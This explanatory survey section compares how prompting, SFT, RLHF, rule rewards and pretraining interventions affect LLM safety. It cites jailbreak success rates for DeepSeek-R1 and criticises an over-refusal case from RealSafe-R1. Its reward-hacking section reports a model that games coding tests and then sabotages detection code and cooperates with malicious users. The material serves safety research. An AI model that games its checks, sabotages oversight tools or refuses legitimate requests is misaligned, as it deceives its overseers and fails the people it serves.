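Askell and colleagues prompted their models with fourteen conversations that contained no refusals, yet the prompt made the models less harmful. On about fifty harmlessness questions, each with a better and a worse answer, the models favoured the better answer more often with the prompt than without it, and larger models tended to do better. In live conversations, the prompted models also often avoided harmful behaviour. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the personality that the prompt gives the assistant.

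To decide which answer a model favoured, they calculated

I(a, q) = log [ P(a | q) / P(a) ]

for each answer a to a question q. The formula measures how much likelier the question makes the answer. It corrects for length, because a long answer has a low probability whatever the question is. Suppose a long refusal has a probability of 10⁻³⁶ by itself and 10⁻³⁰ after the question, while a short harmful reply has 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁸. The refusal scores 13.8 and the harmful reply 6.9, so the model passes. But it is still far more likely to write that harmful reply than that particular refusal. A higher score therefore shows that the model connects such questions with better answers, and says little about how often it would refuse.

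The second measure was toxicity. The models continued 1,000 short passages, half of them labelled toxic, and an automatic detector scored the continuations. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text after both kinds of passage. The prompt significantly reduced toxicity after the non-toxic passages. The reduction after toxic passages grew with model size and became large only at about 12 billion parameters. Context distillation worked about as well as the prompt.

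Askell and colleagues call the prompt's effect modest compared with what a safe assistant needs. They note that people often disagree about what is toxic and that the labels can be biased against minority groups. Methods aimed directly at toxicity, such as fine-tuning on non-toxic text, can reduce it much further. The results are good evidence that a prompt helps, but they only weakly support relying on a prompt alone.

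### Where a base model's refusals come from

*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) compared refusals in base models and their corresponding chat models. The base models refused 48% of harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. Post-training therefore strengthened a behaviour that was already there, but without it the models still went along with about half of the harmful requests.

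These refusals may come partly from text written by other assistants. People have posted many of ChatGPT's answers online since its release in November 2022, including refusals. DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text, for example, included answers from OpenAI's models. Kissane and colleagues compared newer models with Meta's first LLaMA, whose training text predates ChatGPT. In two newer models, chat fine-tuning reinforced a refusal mechanism that the base model already had. In LLaMA, they found evidence that fine-tuning added different or further mechanisms.

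Assistant transcripts in the pre-training data may teach base models to refuse, but transcripts from ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's prompted models already avoided some harmful behaviour in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Ordinary text also contains many examples of people declining to do things, and a prompt that describes a polite, careful assistant makes such replies more likely. To separate the two sources, researchers could pre-train one model on a set of text and another on the same text without the assistant transcripts, then compare how often they refuse.

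### Preference training for one aim or two

RLHF doesn't necessarily add refusals. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers made ordinary requests and chose the better answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which training then treated as the one to avoid.

A reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind. Guessing would be right half the time, so a helpfulness reward model that scores below that on harmlessness comparisons tends to score the more harmful answer higher. For example, a workable plan is more helpful to a would-be bank robber than a refusal, so reinforcement learning with this reward model would push the policy towards giving the plan.

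Bai and colleagues found that models trained only to be helpful were far easier to prompt into harmful responses than models trained to be both helpful and harmless, which were still very helpful. Both kinds went through RLHF, so the difference came from the comparisons used in it. A developer can therefore run every usual training stage and still end up with a model that helps with dangerous requests.

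In Bai and colleagues' harmlessness data, crowdworkers always continued with the more harmful answer, so the conversations got steadily worse. The data covered bad behaviour thoroughly but was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, and the researchers believe this caused subtle problems in RLHF. Larger reward models were less sensitive to the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

### Sparrow's rules

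DeepMind collected more specific safety data for its assistant Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. Raters received one rule at a time and tried to get the model to break it. The researchers then trained a classifier on the raters' judgements to predict whether a conversation broke a given rule.

Under this probing, Sparrow broke the rules in 8% of conversations. DeepMind (2022) says the original prompted model broke them roughly three times as often, which would be about 24%. The two systems differed in more than training, because Sparrow also generated eight candidate replies, half of them using search results, and gave the user the one its reward models scored highest.

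The experiments with different rewards are more informative because all the policies started from the same base model, Chinchilla, and skipped SFT. Training only on people's preferences made the replies much more popular but increased rule-breaking. Adding a reward for following the rules reduced rule-breaking, as did adding hostile conversations to the training prompts. Using both led to the least rule-breaking, and people still substantially preferred the result to the prompted model. Preference training from a base model can therefore make an assistant safer or less safe, depending on the reward and the training conversations.

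DeepMind's SFT model also broke the rules less often than the prompted model, so safety examples can go into SFT, reinforcement learning or both.

The way a system combines the rules affects how much one serious violation matters. In reinforcement learning, Sparrow's rule reward was the ordinary average of the probabilities of keeping each rule. If a reply certainly keeps 22 rules and has only a 1% chance of keeping the last, the average is still 0.96. To choose among finished replies, DeepMind used the geometric mean, which is

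0.01^(1/23) = 0.82

The choice among replies therefore penalised a single clear violation more heavily, at least before the rescaling that DeepMind applied to rewards during training.

Specific rules also produced better data than a general instruction to avoid harm. Raters' agreement on whether a conversation broke any of the specific rules scored 0.53, against 0.37 for the general rule, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. But training failed to reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being, and suspect that persuasive search results also contributed.

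Some harms appear only across many replies. On ambiguous questions about social groups, where the right response was "I don't know", Sparrow's bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. The scale runs from 0, for no tendency towards stereotypes, to 1, for a stereotyped answer every time. The trained model said "I don't know" less often, and when it did answer, it tended to give the stereotyped answer. A preference for definite answers may have caused this, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

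### DeepSeek's safety tests

*DeepSeek-R1* compares the safety of R1 and V3, which share a base model, on 1,120 questions that DeepSeek wrote in Chinese and translated into English. GPT-4o judged each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. One test also used jailbreak instructions, which are worded to get round a model's refusals.

| Answers judged unsafe | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
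| All questions | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| Discrimination | 19.7% | 20.3% |
| Illegal behaviour | 28.9% | 17.3% |
| Harmful behaviour | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Ethical issues | 16.9% | 13.1% |
| All questions, with jailbreak instructions | 85.9% | 36.4% |
| All questions, with DeepSeek's external filter | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| With jailbreak instructions and the filter | 4.3% | 2.3% |

DeepSeek describes R1's own safety as moderate and similar to GPT-4o's. That is reasonable for the ordinary questions, where GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time. With jailbreak instructions, however, GPT-4o's rate was 30.4%, far below R1's. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the scores for other companies' models also include any external filters those companies use.

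DeepSeek's filter looks for words on a list and sends suspicious conversations to V3 for review. It made R1 much safer, but raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 27.3%. The filter is part of DeepSeek's online service, so anyone who downloads R1's weights has to add a similar one or rely on the model's own behaviour.

Independent tests give conflicting results on whether R1 is less safe than V3. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, found that R1 responded safely to 51.6% of prompts in AirBench, which covers company policies and government regulations, and V3 to 38.8%. In a test of unsafe requests to run code, R1 was safe in 49.6% of cases and V3 in 82.2%. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions, about 8 percentage points more than V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* finds some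 evidence that R1 is substantially less safe, and notes that it lacked extensive safety training. The result depends heavily on the kind of request, so no single percentage describes the effect of R1's training.

A count of unsafe answers also doesn't measure how useful each answer is to the person asking. When both models in a pair gave unsafe answers, Zhou and colleagues generally found the reasoning model's more useful. A shortcut that preserves a model's abilities but weakens its refusals can therefore do more harm than the same loss of refusals in a less capable model.

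None of these comparisons includes R1-Zero, and *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve other models but not this one. R1-Zero's reward depended only on correct answers and format, so nothing in its training favoured refusal. It may have kept some of the base model's tendency to refuse, or training may have weakened that tendency, as it weakened the model's ability to follow precise instructions. R1's scores can't show which happened, because R1 had further SFT and a reward model for harmlessness.

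### When more fine-tuning makes a model less safe

An extra stage can weaken earlier safety training. DeepSeek made R1-70B by fine-tuning Llama 3.3, a chat model with safety training, on R1's answers. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the share of safe responses fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on AirBench and from 70.4% to 43.2% in a code test. A team that reuses another company's safety-trained chat model therefore needs to test it again, even after ordinary fine-tuning.

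More SFT can also make a model safer if it includes safety examples. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two reasoning models on safety examples with long reasoning. Both models became safer and kept their performance on six mathematics and programming tests.

Safety training can go too far, as an example in *RealSafe-R1* (2025) suggests. When asked about ways of executing a person, a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 began to list methods that countries have used. The safety-trained version refused. The paper counts the refusal as a success, but a student writing about capital punishment could ask the same question. Whether a refusal is an improvement depends on the purpose of the request, which often isn't clear from the prompt.

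### Reasoning that is hard to check

A reasoning model can produce harmful text before it reaches its final answer. HarmBench is a public safety test on which higher scores are safer. Without the external filter, R1 scored 35% when the judge read both its reasoning and its answer, and 58% when it read only the answer. V3 scored 67%. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes R1's low score largely to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, so the 35% score doesn't mean that R1 gave dangerous help in the other 65% of cases.

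A model's reasoning can also be a warning sign about its answer. Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning and the answers separately for R1 and six smaller models trained on R1's answers.

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests, safe reasoning | 41.1% | 1.7% |
| Direct harmful requests, unsafe reasoning | 22.4% | 34.8% |
| Jailbreak prompts, safe reasoning | 49.0% | 6.5% |
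| Jailbreak prompts, unsafe reasoning | 8.1% | 36.5% |

For direct requests, an unsafe answer followed 61% of the time when the reasoning was unsafe and 4% of the time when it was safe. For jailbreak prompts, the figures were 82% and 12%. A developer could therefore check the reasoning and block an answer before the user sees it if the reasoning is unsafe, though some unsafe answers would still follow reasoning that looked safe.

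Reviewing a model's reasoning only works if a person or program can understand it. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so a reviewer would need to know both and follow changes between them. Automatic checkers have a related problem because developers have to test them against human judgements. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the best checker agreed with people on 88.2% of 272 responses, while a search for typical refusal phrases agreed on only 70.2%. Neither figure shows how well the checker would work on text that people struggle to read.

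If a developer skips SFT and also leaves out a reward for keeping to one language, such as the one DeepSeek used for R1, the model may score slightly better, but its mistakes may be harder to notice.

### When cheating on a task spreads

Answer checkers can reward the wrong behaviour, such as writing a program that makes its tests appear to pass without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied whether reward hacking affects a model's behaviour outside the task. They took a pre-trained model, used additional documents or a prompt to teach it about ways to cheat, and ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks that allowed such cheating and came from Anthropic's own training.

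The model learned to cheat, and then began to misbehave in tests unrelated to earning the reward. For example, it cooperated with people who had malicious aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent, so a developer who tested only the chat would have missed the problem.

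Preventing the cheating worked against the wider misbehaviour, as did using more varied situations in the safety training. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting also reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated. This is probably because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general.

The researchers had deliberately taught the model about cheating and chosen tasks that allowed it, so the 12% isn't an estimate for ordinary training. But the experiment shows that a checker's errors can affect more than the scores on the task it checks. Programming tests can have loopholes too, so using them instead of a learned reward model, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, doesn't remove this risk.

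### Putting safety into pre-training

A developer who plans to shorten post-training could try to make the base model safer. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, changed how small models learned from undesirable text. They compared several methods on three problems: toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code. The best was conditional training, in which an automatic scorer marks each piece of text as good or bad before the model learns from it. The loss for a piece x with mark c is

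L = − log π(x | c)

The model still learns what bad text looks like, but it learns to expect such text after the "bad" mark. When the model is used, the developer supplies the "good" mark, which works much like a short prompt whose meaning the model learned throughout pre-training.

Conditional training reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, including when the researchers chose prompts to provoke it. It also worked much better than ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning with the same kind of feedback. The models kept their general abilities, both before and after fine-tuning on particular tasks, but this doesn't show whether their better behaviour would survive a full round of assistant training. The models were also far smaller than current assistants, and the three problems studied are narrower than deciding which requests to refuse.

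*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) filtered unsafe web text, rewrote some of it in a safer context, and added examples of refusals and moral reasoning. It also marked harmful passages so that the model could avoid generating similar text in use. The share of successful attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on general tests. As with Pleias' SYNTH dataset, some of this material would normally belong to SFT.

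Pre-training text about AI may affect safety, as well as examples of good answers. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. More text about badly behaved AI made the models choose bad behaviour more often, and more text about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these differences but didn't remove them. This is the most direct evidence here that safety from pre-training can survive the later stages, but it doesn't show that those stages are unnecessary, because a model that describes good behaviour in a test may still fail under pressure from a determined user.

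### Comparisons that change two things at once

Several of the comparisons can't show what skipping a stage does to safety, because the safety data changed at the same time.

| Comparison | What else differed |
|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla and Sparrow | Sparrow had training data about the rules, a reward for keeping them and a choice of eight replies |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | The SFT data, the rewards, the safety training and the use of long reasoning |
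| R1-Zero and R1, if someone tested them | R1 had general SFT examples and a harmlessness reward as well as a cold start |
| Llama 3.3 and R1-70B | The new examples taught reasoning, and may have contained too little about safety |

If R1-Zero turned out to be less safe than R1, the cause might be the missing SFT stage or the missing harmlessness reward. In the first case the developer would need to restore SFT, but in the second they might only need to add the reward to reinforcement learning from the base model.

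The experiments by Bai and colleagues and the Sparrow experiments with different rewards avoid this problem because they kept the reinforcement-learning stage and changed its data or reward. They show that safety data matters within a stage. To measure the effect of SFT, a developer could train four models from one base, one for each combination of using or skipping SFT and including or omitting safety data in the later reinforcement learning. The SFT examples would have to contain no safety material, or skipping SFT would also remove safety data. Testing all four models on harmful requests, hostile conversations and harmless requests would show whether SFT makes a model safer by itself or is mainly a convenient place to put safety examples.
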